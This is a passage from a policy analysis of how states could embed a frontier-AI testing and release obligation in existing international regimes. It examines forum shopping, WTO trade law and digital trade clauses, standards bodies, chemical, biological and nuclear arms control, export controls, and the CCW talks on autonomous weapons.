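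Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, expects powerful states to gain most when forums multiply. Small states can choose among forums too, but great powers are better able to found new ones and to punish states that stay away. This advantage is more worrying for frontier AI than for most subjects, because the states best able to pick their forum are home to most of the leading developers. Companies can be selective as well. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms sent representatives to an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but did not appear to give UN meetings the same priority.

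Some institutions do limit the choice of forum. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that WTO rules against coercion outside the organisation channel the most difficult trade issues into it, while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. Drezner likens such limits to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. In his study of the 2001 Doha Declaration on patents and public health, he found that links to other issues and the WTO's reputation discouraged forum shopping for a time. These barriers weaken over the years, he concludes, but a rule against catastrophic risk would have to last longer than they do.

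It is harder to show that choice weakens the rules. Drezner argues that institutions work partly because a single clear rule lets everyone see who has broken it. When there are several rules, a state can break one and point to another that it has kept. Election monitoring is a close parallel to model testing. Judith Kelley's research, as described by Alter and Meunier, found that governments invited monitors they expected to be friendly and, when the reports disagreed, used the differences to defend suspect elections. A developer could do the same with evaluators if one favourable report were enough to end the halt. But Kelley also found advantages in having several groups of monitors. They brought more resources, and fewer governments might have admitted observers if the UN had been the main provider.

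The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is evidence against the premise that rival institutions weaken each other's standards. China founded the bank after becoming dissatisfied with its share of votes at the World Bank, and it opened in January 2016 with 57 members. Critics predicted that borrowers would turn to whichever lender had the weaker environmental and social conditions, pushing standards down. Faude and Parizek found that the relationship between the two banks was closer to a partnership. The new bank used the World Bank's mandate as a template, and in joint projects it relied on the World Bank's judgement of whether borrowers had met the conditions. By July 2019, it had co-financed 55% of its approved investment operations with other development banks.

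They attribute this to the members China wanted to attract. Countries with close ties to the United States demanded a commitment to established lending standards, and China had to satisfy them to build a global membership. Faude and Parizek present the case as a plausibility check on their theory, not a rigorous test, and they acknowledge that the new bank did more of the adjusting. Even so, the case suggests that a rival forum need not lower standards if enough of its members want strict ones.

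The argument therefore works against embedding when states put different versions of a duty in several regimes and a powerful state dislikes the strictest one. It is much weaker when states put the duty in one regime, or when several regimes all refer to the same test.

### What states gain by leaving a forum

Forum shopping has a bad name, but the same freedom to go elsewhere can help states that want better rules.

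Building a rival institution can break a deadlock, and Faude and Parizek offer an explanation. States that benefit from the existing rules cannot tell how serious the complaints against them are, because any government can exaggerate its willingness to leave. Building a rival institution takes money and political effort, so it is a more convincing sign of resolve than a speech. The states defending the existing rules may then accept a compromise they had refused. Meanwhile, both sides lose some of the benefits of cooperation, and the loss grows the longer the split lasts. A long split is a bigger drawback for AI than for development loans if a dangerous model could appear before the two sides settle.

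Pressure from outside can also spread good rules. The Kadi judgment, which annulled a European asset freeze, led to changes at the UN Security Council. Morse and Keohane describe how the Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to review removal requests from people on its sanctions list. From June 2011, the sanctions committee could overrule her recommendation to remove a name only by consensus. By 2013 this had led to 26 removals and 3 refusals. When Denmark proposed the ombudsperson in 2005, few people in the UN system expected the proposal to succeed.

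Weak states can sometimes escape a forum that others dominate. Developing countries, for example, raised the issue of patents in health and biodiversity bodies. This won them more flexibility than American and European companies wanted and helped them resist American pressure for even stricter bilateral agreements, though it did not fundamentally relax TRIPS.

The landmine ban is the best-known example of states leaving a deadlocked forum. In the mid-1990s, the only treaty regulating landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose rules were weak and whose members decide by consensus. Many European governments wanted stricter rules but could not get them there. Campaigners and willing states then negotiated separately and produced the Ottawa Convention, a ban on anti-personnel mines that governments signed in December 1997. It entered into force in less than two years,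 faster than any earlier treaty of its kind. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, which produced a convention that states signed in Oslo in December 2008.

The United States, China and Russia opposed both treaties and have joined neither. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine convention, citing the threat from Russia. Some campaigners have nevertheless proposed the same route for autonomous weapons. Cihon and colleagues write that it could produce progress, but warn that it could also produce weak or unimplemented agreements.

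These precedents are less encouraging for the sample obligation than they appear. A ban on mines can protect civilians even if the largest military powers stay out, because every member that gives up its mines reduces the number in use. An AI treaty without the United States and China could restrict which models its members bought and used, but it could not make either country halt a release. Governments that had accepted a ban for years also withdrew when they feared a neighbour that had never joined, and governments that see frontier models as military assets could leave an AI treaty for the same reason.

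### Would a separate institution end the shopping?

Those who favour a separate institution can point to the WHO's handling of the Children's Vaccine Initiative. Five organisations, including the WHO and the UN children's fund, agreed to create the initiative in 1990 to oversee everything from vaccine research to delivery. The WHO first resisted the plan, then took control of the initiative as a subordinate programme. According to Morse and Keohane, it gave priority to its own vaccine work and restricted the initiative's partnerships with industry. In 1999 the WHO announced that it would close the initiative. The following year a coalition supported by the Gates Foundation founded a vaccine alliance outside the WHO, now known as Gavi, which has been much more successful than the initiative at working with companies.

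An AI unit inside an established organisation could suffer the same neglect, particularly if its testing work upset the industry the host was used to dealing with. Creating a separate vaccine alliance solved the problem of a hostile host, but it added another institution alongside the WHO, which became one of the alliance's partners and had less authority than before.

A new AI body would end forum shopping only if the states with leading developers joined it, treated its decisions as final and kept other organisations from issuing competing approvals. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body might deter forum shopping. The WTO shows how strong this effect can be, since negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. However, the WTO had American support and grew out of decades of narrower trade agreements, during which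 forum shopping and inaction were common. Without similar backing, a new AI body would give states another forum to choose from.

This concern became concrete in July 2026, when the UN held its Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva and, within about a week, governments launched the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Guey and colleagues, who finished their study the month before the launch, interpret the organisation as competitive regime creation. They see it as competing mainly with the Western-led bodies and less with the UN.

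The timing is weak evidence of rivalry with Geneva. China had announced its plan at the same annual conference in Shanghai a year earlier, so the conference probably determined the date. The UN Secretary-General also attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency and has strong reason to choose a friendly quotation, but the Secretary-General's presence is hard to reconcile with open hostility between the organisation and the UN.

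A better test is whether the rules conflict. Morse and Keohane recognise a challenge of this kind only when a coalition dissatisfied with one institution turns to another whose rules or practices contradict or significantly change those of the first. Neither the Geneva dialogue nor the Shanghai organisation clears frontier models for release, so a developer cannot yet choose between them for easier approval. That would change if the Shanghai organisation began to approve models under a looser threshold and its members accepted those approvals. The countries that pressed China's development bank to keep strict standards could restrain the new organisation as members, but Xinhua names none of them among the founders.

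### Four possible remedies

States can remove the choice of forum by giving one institution exclusive jurisdiction over a question. For example, they could agree that only evaluators on a single list can end a halt, so that a certificate from anyone else has no effect. Exclusive jurisdiction is also the clearest remedy for companies. But it binds only the states that accept it, and a powerful state can often get around a rule without formally leaving the treaty.

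States can work around a treaty rule without amending it, as the United States did with the law of the sea. In 2002 Spanish and American officials boarded a North Korean ship and found missiles, but they had to let it go because they had no lawful basis for seizing the cargo. The law of the sea generally requires the consent of the country whose flag a ship flies before another state may board it. In 2003 the United States and ten partners set up an informal initiative and encouraged flag states to agree to boardings in advance. More than a hundred states had joined by late 2012, though China, India and Brazil had not. Bilateral deals could similarly change what members of an AI treaty do while leaving its text intact.

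Conflict clauses are easier to add but accomplish less, because governments can still choose where to take an issue. Raustiala and Victor report that lawyers also dispute whether clauses meant to protect an earlier treaty establish which law has priority.

Benefits reserved for members give states a reason to join a treaty, and they helped bring developing countries into the TRIPS agreement. Members of an AI treaty might reserve market access, advanced chips or shared safety research for one another. This would be most effective against a smaller state that hoped to attract developers with lighter rules. It would be less effective against the United States or China, because each could offer its own benefits to a rival group.

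Under mutual recognition, each forum accepts the other's decisions, much as China's development bank accepted the World Bank's findings on joint projects. For the sample obligation, an approval from either forum would end the halt in both. A major advantage is that rival powers need not agree on a single institution. Without conditions, however, mutual recognition would make forum shopping worse, since every developer could go to the most lenient evaluator and use the approval everywhere. The forums would have to agree on the same capability threshold, the same minimum tests and the right to repeat a test when one side doubted the result. American and Chinese evaluators would then need some access to the other country's most valuable models, which both governments would be reluctant to grant.

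## Trade agreements as a host

Trade agreements are an obvious candidate to host AI rules because trade law ordinarily uses tools such as reserving market access for members and having them accept one another's test results. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States and China. It also has compulsory dispute settlement, which few other regimes have, and a state that ignores a ruling can lose money.

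On paper, a dispute runs as follows:

- the complaining state asks for consultations, which normally last up to 60 days;
- if these fail, it requests a panel, usually of three trade experts, and the other side can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot prevent it;
- either side can appeal on points of law;
- WTO members adopt the final report unless all of them, the winner included, agree to reject it;
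- if the loser still does not comply, the winner can seek permission to withdraw trade benefits equal in value to the trade it has lost.

The penalties do not always change behaviour. The European Union lost a case in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to retaliate against European trade worth about $117 million a year, but the EU kept the ban.

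### What remains of dispute settlement

The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal court, stopped functioning around 2020, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a record of reform talks kept by two WTO specialists. The United States had blocked the appointment of new judges until too few remained to hear a case. A state that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

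Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, reports that this interim arrangement now covers 61 members and roughly 60% of global trade. China and the EU belong to it, so a dispute between them over an AI test could reach a final ruling. The United States does not belong, so it could still block any ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. Trade β Blog's record shows no reported movement on dispute settlement reform since December 2024.

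Governments also settle disagreements without litigation by raising "trade concerns" about one another's rules in WTO committees. By May 2026, members had reported 35% of the 241 concerns raised in the Goods Council since 1995 as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). A complaint about an AI test would probably start in a committee like this, where a government can explain or adjust its rule but faces no penalty for refusing.

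### How existing trade rules apply to AI tests

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory requirements for products and the procedures for checking that products meet them. A government may impose such requirements for safety or national security, among other aims, but the requirements must not discriminate between countries or restrict trade more than necessary. The EU AI Act already requires outside auditors, known as notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems before deployment, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes.

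However, this agreement applies only to goods. A medical device containing AI is a good, but a model that customers reach over the internet is more likely to count as a service. Services fall under the WTO's services treaty, GATS, and many GATS duties depend on which sectors each member has agreed to open. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated American laws against online gambling as a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. A developer's home state could make the same argument about a halt on uncleared models.

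If a test or a halt did break one of these rules, the importing state could invoke the general exceptions. The goods and services treaties both allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided a government does not apply them as arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Both treaties also have a security exception that lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could examine whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. A routine peacetime test fits more easily under the exception for life and health. The security exception is more likely to help governments that want to avoid outside scrutiny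 of models they regard as strategic assets, and they already rely on it to defend export controls.

### Clauses that protect source code

Several digital trade agreements contain a clause intended to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. Under Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific trade pact, now called the CPTPP, no member may require "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for the import, sale or use of software (text on Open Rights Group, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*). The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) is broader and also protects algorithms.

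*USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts this protection among the agreement's most important commitments. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), from the campaign group Public Citizen, objects that it limits independent audits. Which view is right for a mandatory pre-deployment test depends on what the evaluators need to see.

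Suppose Canada requires evaluators to test an American model before it goes on sale there. If the evaluators only give the running model tasks and measure what it can do, Canada does not breach the clause, because it has not asked for any code. Such a test can still reveal a lot. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that in many cases code alone gives little information about an AI system, and people can assess the system only when it is in use.

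The evaluators might also want the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The USMCA protects source code and algorithms expressed in that code. On a natural reading, this does not cover weights, because programmers do not write them, but a developer could argue that they are the valuable part of the algorithm. The governments have not settled this. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, kept by the ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change. It had recorded no legal change to the digital trade chapter by 18 October 2026.

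If Canada demanded the code itself as a condition of sale, it would need to rely on an exception in the USMCA. The exception allows a regulator or court to obtain code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as quoted in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab*. Public Citizen reads this as permitting disclosure only after an investigation has begun, which may be too late to prevent harm. But the word "examination" seems broad enough to cover testing one named model before release. A standing demand for the code of every model would be harder to describe as "specific". A private evaluator would also have to work on behalf of the regulator, because the exception mentions only regulators and courts.

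The CPTPP has no matching exception for examinations. The Software Freedom Law Center's *TPP Article 14* lists compliance with existing regulation among the exclusions, but the relevant paragraph lets governments require companies to modify code, not to show it to officials.

These clauses protect only software owned by a person or company from another member country. The United States could therefore demand code from an American developer without breaching the USMCA. Since most frontier developers would face the sample obligation's tests in their home country, the clauses are a smaller obstacle than critics suggest. They matter most when an importing country doubts the home country's result and wants to repeat the test.

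### How AI standards could gain force through trade law

WTO members have given legal weight to food safety standards written by another body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The FAO and the World Health Organization set up the commission in the early 1960s, and it adopts standards on matters such as pesticide residues. Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995, under the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a national rule that conforms to one is "deemed to be necessary" to protect health. A government may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification.

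The agreement on technical barriers has a weaker version for other goods. If a rule serves a recognised aim such as safety and follows a relevant international standard, a panel presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The complaining state can still try to prove otherwise.

A dispute over sardines shows how a voluntary standard can gain legal force. European law reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters, while a Codex standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the Codex standard as a basis for its law, even though neither Peru nor the EU had signed a treaty on labelling sardines.

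AI safety standards could follow a similar path:

1. An international body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts a standard that defines the capability threshold, the tests and the results a model must achieve.
2. A government passes a law under which no model above the threshold may go on sale until it meets the standard.
3. An exporting country complains that the law keeps out its developers' models. Because the law follows the standard, the complainant has to show why it is nevertheless an unnecessary obstacle.
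4. A second government wants to use a different test. It must base its rule on the international standard unless that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aims.
5. As more governments adopt the standard, developers gain a reason to meet it everywhere, because the same evidence opens many markets.

The main attraction is that states would not have to amend any trade treaty. The standards body could also revise its tests as models improve, and the revised version would carry the same presumption.

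This would work only if WTO panels accepted the standard-setting body as international. The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) reports that speakers at the November 2026 meeting stressed the committee's "Six Principles", which call for standard-setting to be open and transparent. In a 2012 case on tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a dolphin-protection standard as international because states could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. A small club of AI safety institutes might therefore write the best test and still get no presumption for it.

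Legal weight also makes standards more contentious. In 1995 Codex members approved residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and the United States then used those limits in its case against the EU. In 2012 they approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Governments and companies would have similar reasons to fight over an AI capability threshold, and a standard that satisfied all of them might be weak. It could also deter a government from adopting a stricter test, since the government would have to justify any requirement beyond the standard.

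The presumption that rules based on international standards are lawful applies to goods, which makes hosted models a further difficulty. Under GATS, which covers services, a panel judging certain regulations takes international standards into account but makes no such presumption. States could close this gap by adding a presumption for AI services to a digital trade agreement.

Even with that addition, trade law would protect governments that choose to test models but would not require any government to do so. The United States or China could let its developers release untested models without breaching the agreement on technical barriers. The pressure to test would come from lost sales in countries that required it.

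### Do trade bodies treat safety rules as barriers?

The usual objection to putting safety rules in trade law is that trade officials and panels will see them as obstacles to remove. Governments do use the WTO this way. In June 2026, China objected there to a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let regulators exclude "high-risk suppliers" from certain countries. *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, presents the draft as discrimination under the pretext of security. A government could make the same accusation if its country's leading AI model failed a foreign safety test.

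The case law is more favourable to safety rules than the objection implies. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos against a Canadian complaint and confirmed that each member may choose its own level of health protection. Governments may also rely on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. That would help a government concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, on which experts disagree. But the asbestos ban rested on decades of medical evidence, far more than a panel would have when judging a new AI model.

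The way a government applies its rule can decide the case. The United States banned imports of shrimp caught without devices to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not others. The United States then applied the ban more flexibly and tried to negotiate with the complainants, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure. An AI test would be most likely to survive a challenge if a government applied it equally to domestic and foreign models and gave every exporting country the same route to clearance.

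Under trade rules, a halt is harder to defend than a testing requirement. The panel that declined to read WTO rules in light of the Biosafety Protocol also found that the EU had caused undue delay when it in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003. It did not rule that governments must allow such crops to be sold without prior approval. By analogy, an AI halt with published criteria and a timetable could survive a challenge, while an indefinite one might not. But evaluators may struggle to keep to a timetable if they do not yet know how to establish that a very capable model is safe.

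### The Yaoundé conference and its aftermath

The WTO's recent record on digital trade shows how hard it would be to add a new obligation on AI. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. One of their tasks was to renew a 1998 moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which covered software and other digital products.

The United States Studies Centre (2026) attributes the failure to a disagreement between the United States, which wanted a permanent extension, and Brazil, which wanted four years. According to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*, Brazil argued that members should be able to reassess the moratorium in light of technologies such as AI and 3D printing. Time ran out and the moratorium lapsed after 28 years. Digital Watch notes that it had also lapsed between the Seattle conference of 1999 and the Doha conference of 2001, although Junio calls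 the latest lapse its first. Governments are now free to introduce customs duties unless another agreement prevents it.

At the same conference, 66 members decided to go ahead with a plurilateral agreement on electronic commerce. They had asked the whole membership to add it to the WTO's rules in February and December 2025, but failed to get consensus. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) sets out how they will apply it in the meantime. The participants may not impose customs duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. They copied the WTO's dispute procedure into an annex and replaced the missing appeal court with arbitration.

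The agreement enters into force after 45 acceptances. With the EU's acceptance, which counts as 27, it would need only 18 others. World Trade Scanner's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon* gives mid-2027 as the target. Switzerland, one of the participants, is holding a public consultation until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

The final text has no article on AI or source code. An earlier draft, *WTO JSI ecommerce text rev 5*, had one on source code, and the trade journalist Kanth reports that the Biden administration had such provisions removed. The United States later stayed out of the agreement. Participants may return to outstanding issues in future talks, so a source-code clause or a proposal on AI testing could come back.

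Members have since argued mainly about the agreement's legal status. At the General Council in July, the United States insisted that the deal "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India and Pakistan questioned the use of WTO staff and institutions to run it, though Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised the WTO's Director-General for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives states' acceptances, and the EU defended her. The October meeting produced no decision on the moratorium or on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

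Technical committees have been more productive. In November the committee on technical barriers to trade adopted guidelines on voluntary information sharing and discussed 79 trade concerns. WTO members also discuss AI, but largely the equipment it depends on. At a seminar in June, China's ambassador focused on tariffs and supply chains for chips, servers and fibre-optic networks, according to *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展* (Jiao, 2026).

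### The sample obligation in trade law

Trade law can accommodate a required test before sale and, with more legal risk, a halt on sales until a model passes. The closest the e-commerce agreement comes to incident reporting is listing product safety warnings as a possible area of cooperation. Trade law mostly does not cover internal use, because a developer that runs its own model in its own country is not trading. The e-commerce agreement excludes government procurement, so it would not cover the purchase of a model for military use.

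Of these forums, only the WTO includes both the United States and China. China takes part in the e-commerce agreement, but the United States does not. The USMCA includes the United States, and the CPTPP includes neither country.

A government can adopt a test based on an international standard as soon as the standard exists, but a new agreement takes much longer. The e-commerce participants announced their aim in January 2019 and hope to see their agreement in force in mid-2027, more than eight years later. Adding an agreement to the WTO's own rules requires consensus, so a single member can prevent it. Junio reports that 165 of the 166 members supported adding another plurilateral agreement, on investment, but it is still outside those rules.

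Compliance is the weakest point. The WTO has no inspectors who could examine a model, and its panels rely mainly on evidence from the governments in the dispute and from experts. A complaint normally concerns lost trade, and any retaliation is limited to the value of that loss. If a state broke an AI duty by letting its developer release a dangerous model, the release might not reduce other countries' exports. Under the usual formula, those countries could then withdraw few or no trade concessions in response. States would have to write a different penalty into the agreement, such as suspending market access for the developer's products until evaluators had cleared the model.

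## Arms control treaties as a host

Arms control treaties deal with the harm itself, so they avoid trade law's difficulty with dangerous releases that don't reduce any other country's exports. Nearly every state, including the United States and China, belongs to the main ones, and international inspectors check compliance with two of them. But states wrote these treaties to control weapons, and most frontier models are commercial products.

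### Bans that depend on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its parties to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as medicine. A laboratory can therefore legally keep anthrax for vaccine research but not for a weapons programme. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than method, it already covers a pathogen designed with the help of an AI model. The parties have agreed at their review conferences that the ban extends to all relevant advances in science and technology.

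Each party must also "prohibit and prevent" such weapons on its own territory. This duty could cover part of the sample obligation if the parties agreed at a review conference that prevention includes testing frontier models, before release, for their ability to help someone make a pathogen. Like any agreed interpretation, this would need no ratification, but in practice the parties decide by consensus. The test would also address only one kind of danger.

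The Biological Weapons Convention's main weakness is that nobody verifies compliance. Governments are supposed to submit yearly declarations about laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then ran a huge secret weapons programme for well over a decade after joining. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. AI developers could raise the same objection to outside evaluators.

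The parties tried again in December 2022, when they set up a working group whose subjects included verification. Two years later the group nearly agreed on new bodies to review scientific advances and promote cooperation, but it failed to reach consensus. AI has come up partly as a possible tool for inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, though he gave few details. Such a system would use AI to monitor biology but would place no duty on the companies that build AI.

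The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar ban. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, took a model built to find medicines and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours they had 40,000 candidate molecules, including known nerve agents and new molecules. Because the definition depends on purpose, anyone who made one of the new molecules as a weapon would break the ban, even though no official list names it.

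### What inspectors can count

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, and its inspectors visit civilian factories as well as military sites. Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics, but it also killed many soldiers in the First World War. Governments must declare to the OPCW any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and the OPCW can inspect a plant if its site makes more than 200 tonnes. This is the nearest existing precedent for the sample obligation, because crossing a measurable threshold exposes a private company to outside checks even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

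Chemical companies also worry about their secrets, so the convention allows "managed access", under which a plant can shield sensitive equipment while still showing inspectors what they need to see. Evaluators could test a model under similar rules without receiving a copy of it.

By 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles. They have had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and its forces used chemical weapons afterwards. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

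Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals fairly quickly. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to list that family of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. This procedure covers only technical changes to the annexes, so a general duty to test AI models would need a full amendment, which fails if a single member votes against it. For now, the OPCW's scientific advisers have a temporary working group on AI, which can only make recommendations.

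Inspection in the nuclear regime depends even more on physical material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, a system of checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. At each plant, inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

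Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they must judge whether measurement error explains the gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb.

The same sum would not work for a model's weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place and the opening and closing stocks would still match. Inspectors could instead count the specialised chips that developers use to train models, an idea that appears in proposals for a separate AI agency modelled on the nuclear one.

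A second problem is that the treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which include the United States and China, to accept safeguards. These states allow some inspections voluntarily, but nuclear inspectors have no compulsory powers in the two countries with most of the leading AI developers. Both countries would also have to approve any amendment that changed this.

### Export-control groups

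Exporting countries also coordinate through four informal groups. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and civilian technology with military uses, including some computers and software. Members agree on lists of controlled items by consensus and apply them through their own licensing laws. The lists are not based on a treaty, and a member that ignores them faces no penalty.

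China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block additions to that group's list. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies have introduced some matching controls outside the group.

In January 2025 the US government added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its own control list, but in May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights. The Wassenaar lists likewise exempt software in the public domain, because a licence is pointless once anyone can download the item.

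An export licence determines who may receive a model or a chip, but it does not require anyone to test the model. A developer can also deploy an untested system at home without exporting anything. The groups could still support the sample obligation by restricting chip sales to countries that reject it, but only if the main chip-making countries agreed.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

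The longest-running attempt to embed AI rules in an existing arms treaty concerns weapons that find and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that campaigners against landmines left in the 1990s.

On paper, the convention was a good host. It is a framework convention, adopted in 1980, with five protocols that each cover one category of weapon (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). States can add a protocol without reopening the others, and they once did so before a weapon reached the battlefield, with a 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined that protocol, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

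The talks moved slowly. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then created a formal group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 the parties asked this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). This wording let governments work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty.

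The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. They call for a responsible chain of human command, limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the experts had agreed on no specific prohibitions and mostly restated existing laws of war, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. Even so, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that support for treating the draft as a basis for negotiation had grown from 42 states to over 70 in a year.

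Governments then met at a review conference in Geneva in November to decide what the experts should do next. The main proposals and the decision were as follows.

| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
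| United States | non-binding text | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | text whose legal force is undecided | report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a working paper that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia said the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and cited its earlier paper asking for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating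 one.

Under the consensus rule, that majority could not carry the decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one, nor any rules of procedure. Procedure had already displaced debate the year before, when the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. The November talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

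Under the adopted text, the experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. By 2028 they must recommend, also by consensus, whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, because the experts will now draft the instrument itself and not just its elements. The Swiss chair called it a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Twenty days of meetings over two years is not much time to settle a dispute that has lasted since 2013, and any one of the 128 parties can still block a binding result.

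Supporters of a treaty have also pressed their case through the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. A 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York, where more states could take part. In 2025 another draft resolution urged the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a call for the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

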